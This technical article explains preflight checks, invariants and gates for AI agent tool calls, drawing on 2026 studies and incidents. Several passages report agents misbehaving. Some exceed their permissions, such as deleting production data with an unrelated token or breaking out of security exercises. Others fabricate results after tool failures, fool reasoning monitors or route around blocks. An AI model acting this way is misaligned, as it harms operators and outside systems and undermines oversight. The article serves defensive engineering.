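# Cheap checks before consequential actions by AI agents: invariants, probes and gates

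## What a check before an action does

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. The model writes a request, such as a database query or an order to delete a file, and ordinary software called the runtime carries it out and returns the result. Because every request passes through the runtime, the runtime can run a check first. It can count the rows a command would delete, or look up whether anything still uses the file, and hold back the action if the check fails. The idea is old and most of the checks are simple. They matter more now because agents delete records, change databases, deploy software and move money without anyone reading each command, and often give no sign when they have made a mistake.

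### One deletion, from proposal to effect

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested agents on sixteen infrastructure operations. One of them, `delete_orphan_artifact`, illustrates every part of a check before an action. An artifact is a stored file that other jobs may need, such as a dataset or a compiled program. It is an orphan when nothing refers to it any more, so deleting it should harm nobody.

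The agent first reads the artifact's record, which gives a reference count of zero. The model then writes a tool call containing the name of the operation and the identifier of the artifact. The record has not changed yet. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) describes this stage under the heading "Proposals are not effects" and allows only a trusted service outside the agent to turn a proposal into an effect. The runtime hands the call to the tool, a function that translates it into a database statement. The database sets the record's `deleted` field to true, the tool returns a success message, and the runtime passes the message to the model.

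A check can sit at any of four points along this path. The prompt can tell the model to make sure the artifact has no users. This takes almost no work to set up, but the model may get the answer wrong or ignore the instruction. The runtime can count the references itself before it releases the call. That works for any tool, though another job may add a reference between the count and the deletion (the check-use gap). The tool can refuse to delete an artifact that has references, but this covers only deletions made through that tool, and an agent with a command line can delete things in other ways. The database can attach the condition to the write, though it can only test data it stores. The test and the change then happen together, whoever is writing.

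A check can also miss a change that is recorded somewhere it doesn't read. Zheng and colleagues made the deletion conditional on the artifact's own record. They then had another job register a reference in a separate table, which left that record unchanged. The check passed and the deletion went through in all twenty trials.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, measured how much the position of a check matters. Their agents had to count catalog records that met several conditions, using a service with hidden faults. One fault made the service ignore a condition and return a number that was too large. The check required the number of records meeting A and B, plus the number meeting A but not B, to equal the number meeting A. A service that ignores B fails this check. Seven open-weight models with no guard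 gave wrong counts in 74.0% of the faulty runs. The rate was 70.1% when the runtime passed them the failed check as a warning, and 1.7% when it withheld the number. For three GPT-5.6 models, withholding the number reduced the rate from 70.2% to 0.5%, so newer models needed the enforcement just as much. The guarded agents usually answered that they could not determine the count, rather than finding the right one.

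Those were reads, whereas *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) tested actions by having GPT-4 agents repair failing web services. When the agents could use command-line tools freely, they made the service measurably worse in 27 of 30 incidents. When a runtime accepted only a few types of action and validated each request before running it, they made the service worse in none of 30. With so few incidents, the true rate under the restricted runtime could still be as high as 12%. The experiment also limited the types of action and added validation at the same time, so it cannot show which change reduced the harm.

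### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from programming. *Soteria* (2026), which describes a system for planning agents' actions under formal rules, gives each tool *a* a contract of two formulas, a precondition *P*ₐ on the tool's inputs and a postcondition *Q*ₐ on its inputs and outputs. Whether a deletion is safe also depends on the system's current state, because the same command with the same identifier can be harmless at one time and destructive later. Zheng and colleagues write the safety condition as *P*(*u*, *s*), where *u* is the proposed change and *s* is the state of the system.

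| Term | Meaning | In the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | The software that receives the model's tool calls and carries them out | The program that holds the delete call until it has counted the references |
| Invariant | A statement about the system that must stay true | Every reference points to an artifact that exists |
| Precondition | A fact that must be true immediately before the action | No reference points to this artifact |
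| Postcondition | A fact that must be true immediately after the action, if it did what its author intended | This artifact's record now shows it as deleted |
| Preflight check | Any test that runs before the action takes effect | Counting the references |
| Tripwire | A preflight check that should never fail in normal work, so that a failure stops the action | The agent took the artifact from a list of orphans, so a count above zero means that something has already gone wrong |
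| Gate | The rule that turns a check's result into allow, block or ask a person | Zero: allow. One or more: block. No answer: ask a person |
| Probe | A small test request to a live system, to see how it responds | Asking the reference service about an artifact that has three users, to see whether it returns three |

The precondition follows from the invariant, because a deletion can leave a reference pointing at nothing only if a reference to that artifact exists. The probe checks that the service doesn't return zero for everything. If it did, a count of zero would be little evidence that no references exist.

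### Loud and silent failures

If the deletion goes wrong, the database may return "permission denied", which the agent can read and respond to. But the database may also delete an artifact that was still in use, and the agent then receives the same success message as it would for a correct deletion.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) distinguishes three outcomes by specifying the intended effect before anything runs. An action succeeds if its real effect matches the intended one. It fails cleanly if it is refused or does nothing. It fails silently if it has the wrong effect and raises no error. A clean failure wastes a step, but the effect of a silent failure stays in the system, and later steps build on it.

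The data an agent reads can also contain silent failures. Dip and colleagues sent slightly wrong queries to 15 public research APIs (the interfaces through which programs query a service). Eleven of them made at least one silent error. They ignored a misnamed filter, dropped a value with a typo, or cut a list short, and returned a success code each time. An agent that asks such a service for references to an artifact may get a count of zero when references exist, with no sign of an error.

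Agents handle explicit errors much better than plausible wrong values. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on multi-step tasks, with one fault injected per run. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of runs. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%, they did so in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how often they detected the fault, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of the runs in which nothing was wrong. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found a similar difference in agents' answers. Agents asserted something false or unsupported in 38.3% of runs after receiving partial data, compared with 15.3% after a permission error. One agent received half of the rows, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.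 Many of the models in these two studies were small or old, but DeepSeek-V4, the best of the four in the second study, still fabricated in 27.2% of its partial-data runs.

Better prompts help in some cases. Asking the agent to check each result made no difference in Kraishan's runs, but *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that adding one sentence, which named a failure state the agent could report, cut dishonest answers by an order of magnitude. Dip and colleagues' results suggest that a prompt can get an agent to admit a failure only if the agent already has evidence of it. Permission to answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2% when the agent could also see a failed check, and had no effect otherwise.

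An agent's review of its own work has the same shortcoming. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the official tests to grade the first complete solutions of ten command-line agents. The agents went on to check their solutions in 99.53% of runs and caught 61.43% of the wrong ones. When a check found no error, the solution was correct only 51.52% of the time, though this figure depends on how many solutions were wrong to begin with as well as on the quality of the checks. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time.

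Tests that run afterwards can miss damage for a different reason. Althoubi points out that a test passes if it does not cover the part that the action damaged, and that an automatic rollback starts only when it detects an error. In the deletion, that evening's test suite passes unless some test happens to load the missing artifact. A second model reading the transcript does not reliably catch what the tests miss. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had processed a $686 refund, though the database had no record of it. For the same amount of human review, simple text classifiers found four to eight times as many such false successes as the best model judge. A postcondition check queries the database for the refund.

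The argument for checking before the action is that a wrong answer at that point causes only a delay. The check will occasionally block a safe action, a drawback that Althoubi openly accepts. Such a check is also narrow, since it can show that nothing refers to the artifact but not whether deleting the artifact is a good idea.

### What the runtime can take back

When a check misses a problem, the harm depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Bindschaedler sorts actions into four effect types by how the runtime can recover when an action fails.

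- A restartable action is safe to repeat, because doing it twice leaves the same result as doing it once. Restarting a service is the standard example.
- A reversible action has a mechanical inverse. If the runtime added three servers, it can remove three.
- A compensatable action needs its own recovery steps, which the plan must spell out in advance. An agent that drains traffic away from a service has to include the step that brings the traffic back.
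- An irreversible action has no way back. The runtime blocks it unless a person authorises it through a separate channel. Bindschaedler puts payments and messages to users here.

The types describe recovery and not safety, as Bindschaedler notes: a reversible action can do plenty of harm before anyone reverses it.

Whether deleting data is reversible, compensatable or irreversible depends on the setting. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists it as irreversible, along with sending money, and that is a sensible default. In Zheng and colleagues' system, though, deletion only sets a field to true, so setting it back to false restores the artifact. If the tool erases the file itself, the deletion is reversible when the runtime holds a good copy, compensatable when a build system can produce an acceptable replacement from source, and irreversible when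 that file was the only copy.

*CoAgent* (2026) shows how a preparation step can make an irreversible command reversible. After a plain `DROP DATABASE`, nothing can reconstruct the database. CoAgent's version of the tool first saves the database's structure and all its rows to a temporary directory, so the command can be undone. CoAgent empties that directory once the agent's session commits its work, and the deletion is then final.

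Restoring an earlier state exactly takes more than a backup. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. In their scheme, a backup lowers an action's risk class only if the runtime confirms before the call that the backup succeeded. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) similarly counts deleting a file from a remote store as irreversible if the runtime does not control the store.

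Waghmare and Sufi also tested undo procedures, and several did less than they were supposed to. Undoing a Git commit did not restore a merge that had been in progress. Dropping a newly created table to undo its creation made the database look exactly as it had before the agent touched it, but also destroyed a row that someone else had since added. A team that has never restored from its backup does not know which effect type its deletions have.

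### Where the idea comes from

Programmers have written down conditions of this kind for more than half a century. In 1969 Tony Hoare proposed reasoning about programs in triples, written {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, which mean that if *P* is true before the command *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then *Q* is true afterwards. An assertion checks such a condition while the program runs and stops the program if the condition is false. In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer's design by contract made preconditions, postconditions and invariants part of each component's published interface. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) applies Hoare's triples to language models by treating the call to the model as the command *C*.

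The idea of validating at the last moment comes from databases. Under optimistic concurrency control, a transaction proceeds without locking anything, and the database checks at commit whether the data it read has changed. Sagas, a 1987 design for long transactions, also come from databases. Each step in a saga has a matching step that compensates for it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) traces its four-way classification of agent actions, which is closely related to Bindschaedler's, to sagas.

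The third ancestor is runtime verification, in which a monitor compares the events of a running program with a formal rule. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, give a rule that would suit the artifact: no `delete_resource(r)` unless an earlier event in the session shows that the agent owns *r*. They also note that, unlike ordinary software, an agent can rewrite its own plan or instructions halfway through, and that some conditions can't be checked by a fixed procedure. In their example, deciding whether food is rotten may depend on the judgement of a fallible model. Much of the appeal of counting references as a check is that it needs no such judgement.

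### Mistakes and evasion

All of this assumes an agent that makes mistakes but does not try to get past the check. Althoubi assumes "a buggy or hallucinating agent, not a malicious one". Bindschaedler does too, and also excludes prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the data an agent reads. An agent determined to delete the artifact could remove the references first, and the count would then correctly be zero. Preventing this requires both isolation, which limits the systems the agent can reach, and permissions that do not let it edit references.

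In practice, it is hard to tell a mistake from evasion. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one in which the runtime blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues treat this single study with caution. But an agent can behave this way without bad intent. A block leaves the task unfinished, so the agent looks for another way to finish it, and that way may be unchecked.

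## Choosing which facts to check

Many conditions must be true for a deletion to be safe, but a runtime can test only those that somebody has written down. A practical way to choose them is to review cases where an agent did damage and find which condition was false. Five cases from 2026 supply most of a useful list, though the evidence for them is uneven. The companies involved described two of them first-hand, news sites reported two others from developers' Reddit posts, and in the fifth a broadcaster denies that AI was to blame.

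### What was false in five cases

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential error during a routine task in staging, the environment where developers try out changes before customers see them. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, the agent decided to fix the error by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosts PocketOS. It found in an unrelated file an access token that Crane had created for managing web domains, and used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. The request deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

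The false assumption was that the volume belonged only to staging. The agent later wrote that it had guessed this without checking whether the environments shared the volume. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but the outcome alone shows that the assumption was false. Railway has to keep track of which service uses a volume in order to run that service, so one lookup of the volume's identifier should have been enough to show that production depended on it.

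Crane wrote while the data was still missing, and reported that the backups had been lost with the volume. In the provider's later account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that Railway recovered the database and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in its interface. Crane also says that every Railway token carries full permissions, while Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. They agree that this token could delete the volume. Secondhand reports also introduce errors. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model.

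The July case was reported in a Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) retells in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database of a personal website. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the Prisma database toolkit that compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it wipes and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address as the shadow database's address. Prisma reset all 22 tables and rebuilt the database from outdated instructions that omitted two of them, so those two disappeared. Much of the content was recovered from backups and other sources.

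The false assumption here was that the address pointed to a disposable database. The runtime could have compared the address in the command with the production address in the project's settings. This check needs no network connection and takes well under a millisecond. Because one database can have several addresses, a list of permitted scratch databases is safer than a list of forbidden ones. A filter that searched the command for words such as `DROP` would have found nothing, since the command looks like a harmless comparison.

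In September another developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a test copy of a project on a Windows computer. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the agent had instructions to leave the original files alone and that ten earlier tasks had gone well. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest retelling in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. An existing script could not update the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to, leaving the junctions themselves in place. It logged 55,550 deleted files in 103 seconds. Only 7,332 belonged to the old copy, and the developer believes the other 48,218 were the live project.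 The script also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. The Reddit post about the incident has since disappeared, and nobody has independently confirmed the loss.

The false assumption in that case was that everything the script could reach from the copy's folder was part of the copy. A short program can test this by converting each path to its real location and checking that it is inside the folder. The instruction to leave the originals alone did not help, because nothing in the script showed that the agent was touching them.

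The October case is the weakest evidence about agents. The production company Mastiff lost the finished edit of a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, weeks before the premiere. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) cites the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, whose sources said the deletion followed Mastiff's decision to let an AI agent onto its server. The programme director of TV4, which was to air the series, denied that an agent had acted independently and blamed the "human factor". The director also said the backup had not worked. If so, the assumption that there was a working backup was false, which matters whoever deleted the files. The raw footage survives, but editors have to cut the season again from scratch.

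In this case, a quick check could have confirmed that a backup file existed, but not that the backup worked. Testing that means restoring from it, which is far too slow to do before every deletion. Instead, the runtime can quickly read the date of the last successful restore and stop the deletion if that date is missing or old.

In Anthropic's own case, the fact to check was where the agent was working. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find hidden text on a fictional company's machine. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install software, and 15 real systems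 installed it.

The false assumption was that the environment was isolated, and the people running the tests could have checked it. They could have had a program inside the sandbox try to reach an outside address, and started the exercise only if the attempt failed. This check takes seconds, whereas the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. One failed attempt doesn't prove isolation, though, because a sandbox may have several routes out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that validating all internet access paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The next month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asked the company's testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation.

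Those exercises also depended on the model being able to reach its fictional target, which nobody had confirmed. In two of the incidents, the model could not reach the target or had difficulty doing so, and turned to the internet instead. One model scanned about 9,000 outside machines. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm in advance that each exercise has a solution. The company first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but by September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned with a bias and acted recklessly. It still believes that working isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

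### Seven facts worth checking

| Fact | A concrete test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Right environment | Look up which environment owns the identifier or address in the call, and compare it with the one the task names. For a sandbox, try each route to the outside and require every attempt to fail | A text comparison, or a few network requests |
| Right target | Convert every path, link and alias to its real location, and require that location to lie inside the place the task names | One file-system call per path |
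| Expected size of the change | Count the rows or files the command would affect, and compare the count with a number fixed beforehand | One count, which can be slow on a very large table |
| Current authority | Look up whether this task has permission for this operation on this resource, and whether anyone has withdrawn it | One lookup |
| Effect not already applied | Search the record of completed operations for this operation's identifier | One lookup |
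| Dependants absent | Count the references, services or open sessions that use the target | One query for each place where dependants can appear |
| Working way back | Read the date of the last successful restore, and confirm that the copy lies outside the reach of the command | One lookup, plus a scheduled restore test that may take hours |

The PocketOS deletion would have failed the tests of environment, authority and dependants, and probably the one for a way back, since the company's ordinary backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. Failing any one of these tests would have been enough to stop the deletion. The overlap is useful because each test takes little effort and a team can't know in advance which of them it will have written badly.

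To test authority, the runtime has to compare the request with what somebody gave the task permission to do. A valid token shows only what its holder is able to do. Railway checked the token, which was valid, and Abdelwahab explains that the service honoured the request exactly as it would have honoured one from a deployment script. But the task was in staging and had no permission to delete any volume. Claude Opus 4.7 made a related mistake in Anthropic's exercises. It correctly identified its target as a real company, but treated the company as part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise machine.

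The size test has to count everything the command will affect, so it should use the same query or the same way of walking through folders as the command itself. In the September case, a count that did not follow junctions would have returned the expected 7,332, and the script would still have deleted 55,550 files. A ceiling helps even when nobody knows the right number. For example, a task to remove one customer's duplicate invoices should not affect ten thousand rows.

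None of the five cases involved an effect that had already been applied, but the problem is familiar wherever software repeats a request. For example, an agent sends a payment, loses the connection before the reply arrives, and sends the payment again. A check for an earlier payment works only if both attempts carry the same identifier, so the runtime should derive the identifier from something stable, such as the invoice number, rather than generate a new one for each attempt.

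*Cleaning Up After Claude Worktrees* (Owain.Codes, 2026) describes a small clean-up script that tests for target and dependants together. Each working copy of a project has its own database, and the script removes databases whose working copies no longer exist. The original script picked databases by the first part of their names, so after the developer renamed the main database, it no longer recognised the older copies and left them on the server. The new version tags each database it owns, compares the databases with Git's current list of working copies, and offers a dry run. The old mistake was harmless because the script deleted too little, but with a different rename, the same name matching could have selected a database that belonged to something else.

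### Which rules a check can enforce

All seven facts are suitable because they concern the present or the past. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out mathematically which rules a gate can guarantee. The gate in this theory has access to the actions that have already taken effect, the agent's proposed action, and a fixed set of yes-or-no facts that other software supplies. It must never let through a sequence of actions that breaks the rule or interfere with one that keeps it.

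A gate can meet both demands only if every violation of the rule happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can undo it. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property. The gate must also be able to detect that moment from the information it has. Ray proves that these two conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. When they hold, a simple gate can track the history and block any action that would be the first to break the rule.

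A gate can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient by adding the proposed transfer to what the recipient has already received that day and blocking it if the total exceeds the limit. With a limit of $1,000 and $800 already sent, the gate allows a transfer of $200 and blocks one of $201. It needs a running total for each recipient and a clock that the agent can't change. A rule that the agent sends nothing after the user withdraws access is simpler to enforce, because the gate only has to record whether the withdrawal has happened.

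No gate of this kind can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because the confirmation still lies in the future when the agent proposes the payment. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come and nobody can get the money back, but if it blocks the payment, it stops an agent that might have confirmed a minute later. A team can often replace such a rule with one about the past, for example that the agent makes no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. A gate can enforce this rule, though it is weaker because one payment can still stay unconfirmed forever. The test for a working way to undo an action is a similar replacement. Nobody can check before a deletion that a future restore will succeed, so the runtime checks that a recent one did.

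Rules that need judgement cause a different problem. Ray gives the example of a rule against emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. The gate can check the recipient exactly, but any method of deciding whether the text contains personal information will sometimes be wrong. The team then has to trade off missed violations against false blocks. The available information limits how good that trade-off can be, and Ray shows that no combination of rules using the same information can improve on the best one.

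The trade-off between missing harmful instructions and blocking harmless ones can be severe. Ray had 23 models and dedicated classifiers score 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful, and set each one's threshold to meet a target miss rate. At a target of 5%, every one of them had to block everything. The small sample explains much of that result, because Ray's method needs at least 19 harmful examples to support a 5% target and each calibration used only half of the 35. At a target of 10%, the sample was large enough, and Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, missed 1% of the harmful instructions and blocked 78% of the harmless ones. Stronger judges with more context would do better, but they would still need a threshold, whereas a comparison of two addresses does not.

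Ray's guarantee for exact rules holds only if the supplied facts are correct. If the record of environments lists a production volume as staging, the gate will enforce the rule correctly and still allow the deletion.

It also helps to keep the rules simple enough that a program can detect any written so badly that they never block anything. A program can do this for limits, quotas and withdrawals of access, where totals only rise and the rule compares them with fixed numbers. Ray proves that once a rule language allows two counters that can rise and fall and be tested for zero, no program can always tell whether a given rule will ever block anything.

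### When a check pays for itself

A check costs something to run and sometimes stops a safe action, so it is not worth adding to everything. Suppose that a proposed action violates the condition with probability *p*, and that a violation costs *L* if it goes through. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the team pays *c* to run it and still loses *p*(1 − *r*)*L* on average, where *r* is the share of violations that the check catches. It also pays for false blocks. If the check stops a share *f* of safe actions and each such stop costs *B*, that adds (1 − *p*)*fB*. The check is worth running when it lowers the total, which simplifies to:

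*p* · *r* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *B*

This example uses invented but plausible figures for deletions in a production database. One proposed deletion in 500 is wrong (*p* = 0.002), the check catches 90% of the wrong ones (*r* = 0.9), and a wrong deletion costs $100,000. The check costs one cent to run and blocks 5% of safe deletions, and each false block costs $20 of somebody's time. The left side is 0.002 × 0.9 × $100,000 = $180. The right side is $0.01 + 0.998 × 0.05 × $20, or about $1.01, so the check saves nearly 180 times what it costs.

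Almost all of that cost comes from false blocks. Over a thousand such deletions, running the check costs $10, while about 50 false blocks cost $998. The check stops 1.8 wrong deletions on average, so reviewers see about 28 safe deletions for every wrong one among those blocked. Making a check more precise is usually worth more than making it faster.

If the agent is instead deleting a cached image that the system can regenerate for $2, and the other figures stay the same, the left side falls to 0.002 × 0.9 × $2, or about a third of a cent, while the right side is still $1.01. The agent should delete the image without checking, because even a check that never blocked a safe action would cost one cent to save about a third of a cent.

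*p* is the hardest figure to estimate, because few teams have seen enough wrong deletions. Its exact value hardly matters for the database, since the check breaks even when about one deletion in 90,000 is wrong, and an agent would need a very long record with almost no wrong deletions before anyone could be confident that its error rate was lower. The loss *L* also depends on what can be recovered. PocketOS got its data back, so its loss was the outage and the days that Crane and the rental companies spent rebuilding bookings by hand from payment records, calendars and emails. An untested backup is a reason to assume a high *L*, because it may fail when it is needed.

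Further checks are worth less than the first because they can catch only the errors that earlier checks missed. If a second check catches 90% of the wrong deletions that the first misses, it saves $18 per deletion, still well above its cost. But if it reads the same fact from the same source, it catches almost none of them and adds its own false blocks. The seven facts in the table are useful together mainly because they tend to be false for different reasons.

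Estimates of *r* and *f* from a fixed set of examples can also mislead, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent with and without a gate on 389 tasks in which someone had planted hostile instructions in the data. In 34 tasks the attack succeeded only without the gate, and in 5 it succeeded only with the gate. Ray tested attacks rather than honest mistakes, but when an agent makes a mistake, *r* should likewise include the damage from whatever it tries after being blocked.

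### Why the runtime should read the facts itself

Asking the agent would be the easiest way to get any of these facts, but it would have failed in most of the five cases because the agent held the same false belief that led to the damage. The PocketOS agent would probably have said yes if asked whether the volume belonged only to staging. In the July case, the agent had in effect already said the database was disposable, by passing the production address under a setting reserved for disposable databases.

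Asking the agent to investigate first is of limited help, because it can misread the evidence. In Anthropic's exercises, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. Most of the evidence indicated that it was, but the model concluded that it was working in a replica of the whole internet and carried on. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same run, it continued the attack most of the time. Mythos 5 saw that the date on the machines was in 2026, which was correct, and took this as proof that the environment was staged.

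Anthropic then showed individual outputs from that run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to read the outputs as signs of a real system. This suggests that the model could understand the evidence, but that its preceding hours of work on the task had affected its interpretation. A second model that reads the first one's reasoning can make the same error. Anthropic's monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was a simulation. If a program instead tries to open a connection and records whether it succeeded, the result doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

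For the same reason, the runtime should take the identifier from the call it is about to release, not from the agent's description of that call. It should then query the system that holds the answer, using the runtime's own credentials. Models can misreport even a version number, which matters for checks whose results must still be true at the time of the write. The choice of source matters too, because in the PocketOS case Railway's own interface was misleading about whether backups existed.

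Instructions to the agent need the same caution. The prompts in Anthropic's exercises told the model it had no internet access, so a model that reached the real internet had reason to think it was looking at something else. Anthropic now recommends "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording stays valid even if the sandbox is misconfigured.

The agent's expectation is still useful. Before the September deletion, the runtime could have required the agent to state how many files it meant to delete, and then counted them itself. If the agent had answered about 7,300, the mismatch with the runtime's count of 55,550 would have stopped the script. But if the agent had counted by following the same junctions, it would also have answered 55,550, and the check would have passed. A better source for the expected number is a record that the software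 made when it first built the copy.

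## Checking the proposed command or tool call

When the runtime receives a tool call, it already has the name of the tool and the arguments, and it can look up the current state of whatever they refer to. A short function can take these three things and return a decision. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write it as:

*g*(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

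The checking function only reads data and calls no model, so it always gives the same answer for the same call in the same state, and a person can later trace why it stopped an action. If it rejects the call, the runtime doesn't run the tool and sends the model the reason instead of a result. The simplest checking functions test only whether the call makes sense, without reading the database.

### Is the command well formed?

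Althoubi tested such a function on shell commands, the typed instructions that agents use to run programs. The test set has 9,930 commands for 482 programs on one Linux machine. Of these, 1,986 are valid examples from tldr, a collection written and maintained by people. Althoubi made the other 7,944 by damaging valid commands. Equal numbers of these name a program that doesn't exist, contain broken syntax, use a long option (a switch such as `--recursive`) that the program doesn't have, or use a short option (such as `-r`) that it doesn't have.

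The checker has the shell parse the command without running it, checks whether the program exists, and compares each option with a list taken from the program's help text. Together, these tests caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. The median check took 2.55 milliseconds, though building the list of options for a new program can take about three seconds.

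All 198 false blocks came from the option test, because help texts are incomplete or hard for a program to read. For example, `grep` accepts `--colour` as a spelling of `--color`, but the extracted list may omit it. The syntax and program tests made no false blocks and caught half of the invalid commands. Althoubi therefore suggests letting these two tests block a command while the option test only warns. Skipping the most ambiguous options, those with one dash and several letters, reduced the false alarm rate to 7.0% and missed no additional errors. But none of the damaged commands had an error in such an option, so the benchmark could not show whether skipping them would let errors through.

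The false-block rate is more informative than the catch rate. Althoubi counted a command's syntax as broken if the shell's parser rejected it, and the checker uses the same parser, so a perfect score on those commands was certain. The same is true of commands that call missing programs. The valid commands came from people, so they are a fairer test. Althoubi also tried 42 commands written by a Claude model, but all were valid, so the study can't show how many of a model's real errors the checker would catch. Even the two exact tests can make mistakes in practice, because the program lookup misses user-defined shortcuts and the parser rejects unfinished fragments.

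The shell would reject most of these commands anyway, so checking first helps mainly when a command has several steps. Suppose an agent writes `rm -r site && build-site` to delete a folder and then rebuild it, but no program called `build-site` exists. The shell would delete the folder before reporting the error. If the runtime first checks that both programs exist, it can reject the command before the folder is deleted.

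An action can pass these tests and still be unwise, because they check only whether it is well formed. The `prisma migrate diff` command from the July case would have passed all three, since only its address was wrong.

### Edits that land in the wrong place

Coding agents often change a file by sending an edit to a tool, which has to find the right place in the file. Althoubi's second benchmark covers 640 edits to 224 Python files. For each edit, Althoubi first specified the correct final file, then wrote the edit in several formats and introduced mismatches like those that arise when a file changes after an agent has read it, such as a target that had moved by a line or had different indentation.

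| How the tool finds the place | Correct edits after a mismatch | Wrong place, no error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Standard diff, which quotes the surrounding lines | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Closest match to the quoted text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

If an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 and the file has shifted by one line, the tool replaces the wrong lines and reports success, because those line numbers still exist. Editing by line number after a one-line shift corrupted 99.1% of the files. An edit that quotes the old text fails with an error if it can't find that text, and the agent can then read the file again. Identifying a function by its name changed the wrong function in 12.7% of cases even when the file had not changed, because some files contain several functions with the same name.

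Using quoted text to locate an edit is safe only if the tool refuses ambiguous matches. When Althoubi let the tool use the first match, 2.0% of the exact-text edits silently went to the wrong place. Approximate matching is much riskier when an edit has several parts, because each part quotes less text. Its silent error rate rose from 2.3% for single-part edits to 39.3% for multi-part edits. Althoubi's own tool accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90% similar and clearly better than the next candidate. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but applied only 51% of the single-part edits affected by a mismatch, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching.

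The same idea can improve other tools. For example, if a tool for deleting volumes required the environment's name as well as the volume's identifier, the runtime could check that the two match.

### Checking the call against the database

A well-formed call can still break a rule that depends on the data. Reddy and colleagues studied such calls in the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers by changing records in a database. A policy document tells the agent which changes the airline allows, but the tools don't enforce it. The cancellation tool, for example, may check that a reservation exists and then cancel it, even if the fare rules forbid the cancellation. In 78% of the failures by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error.

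Reddy and colleagues wrote four functions of the kind described above. They call them gates, a term that covers both the check and the decision. They then compared the blocked calls with the benchmark's reference solutions and counted a block as correct if the reference solution did not make the blocked change.

| What the gate requires | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The fare, timing, insurance and flight status permit the cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) |
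| The agent has read the record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| The baggage change follows the free allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 (100%) |

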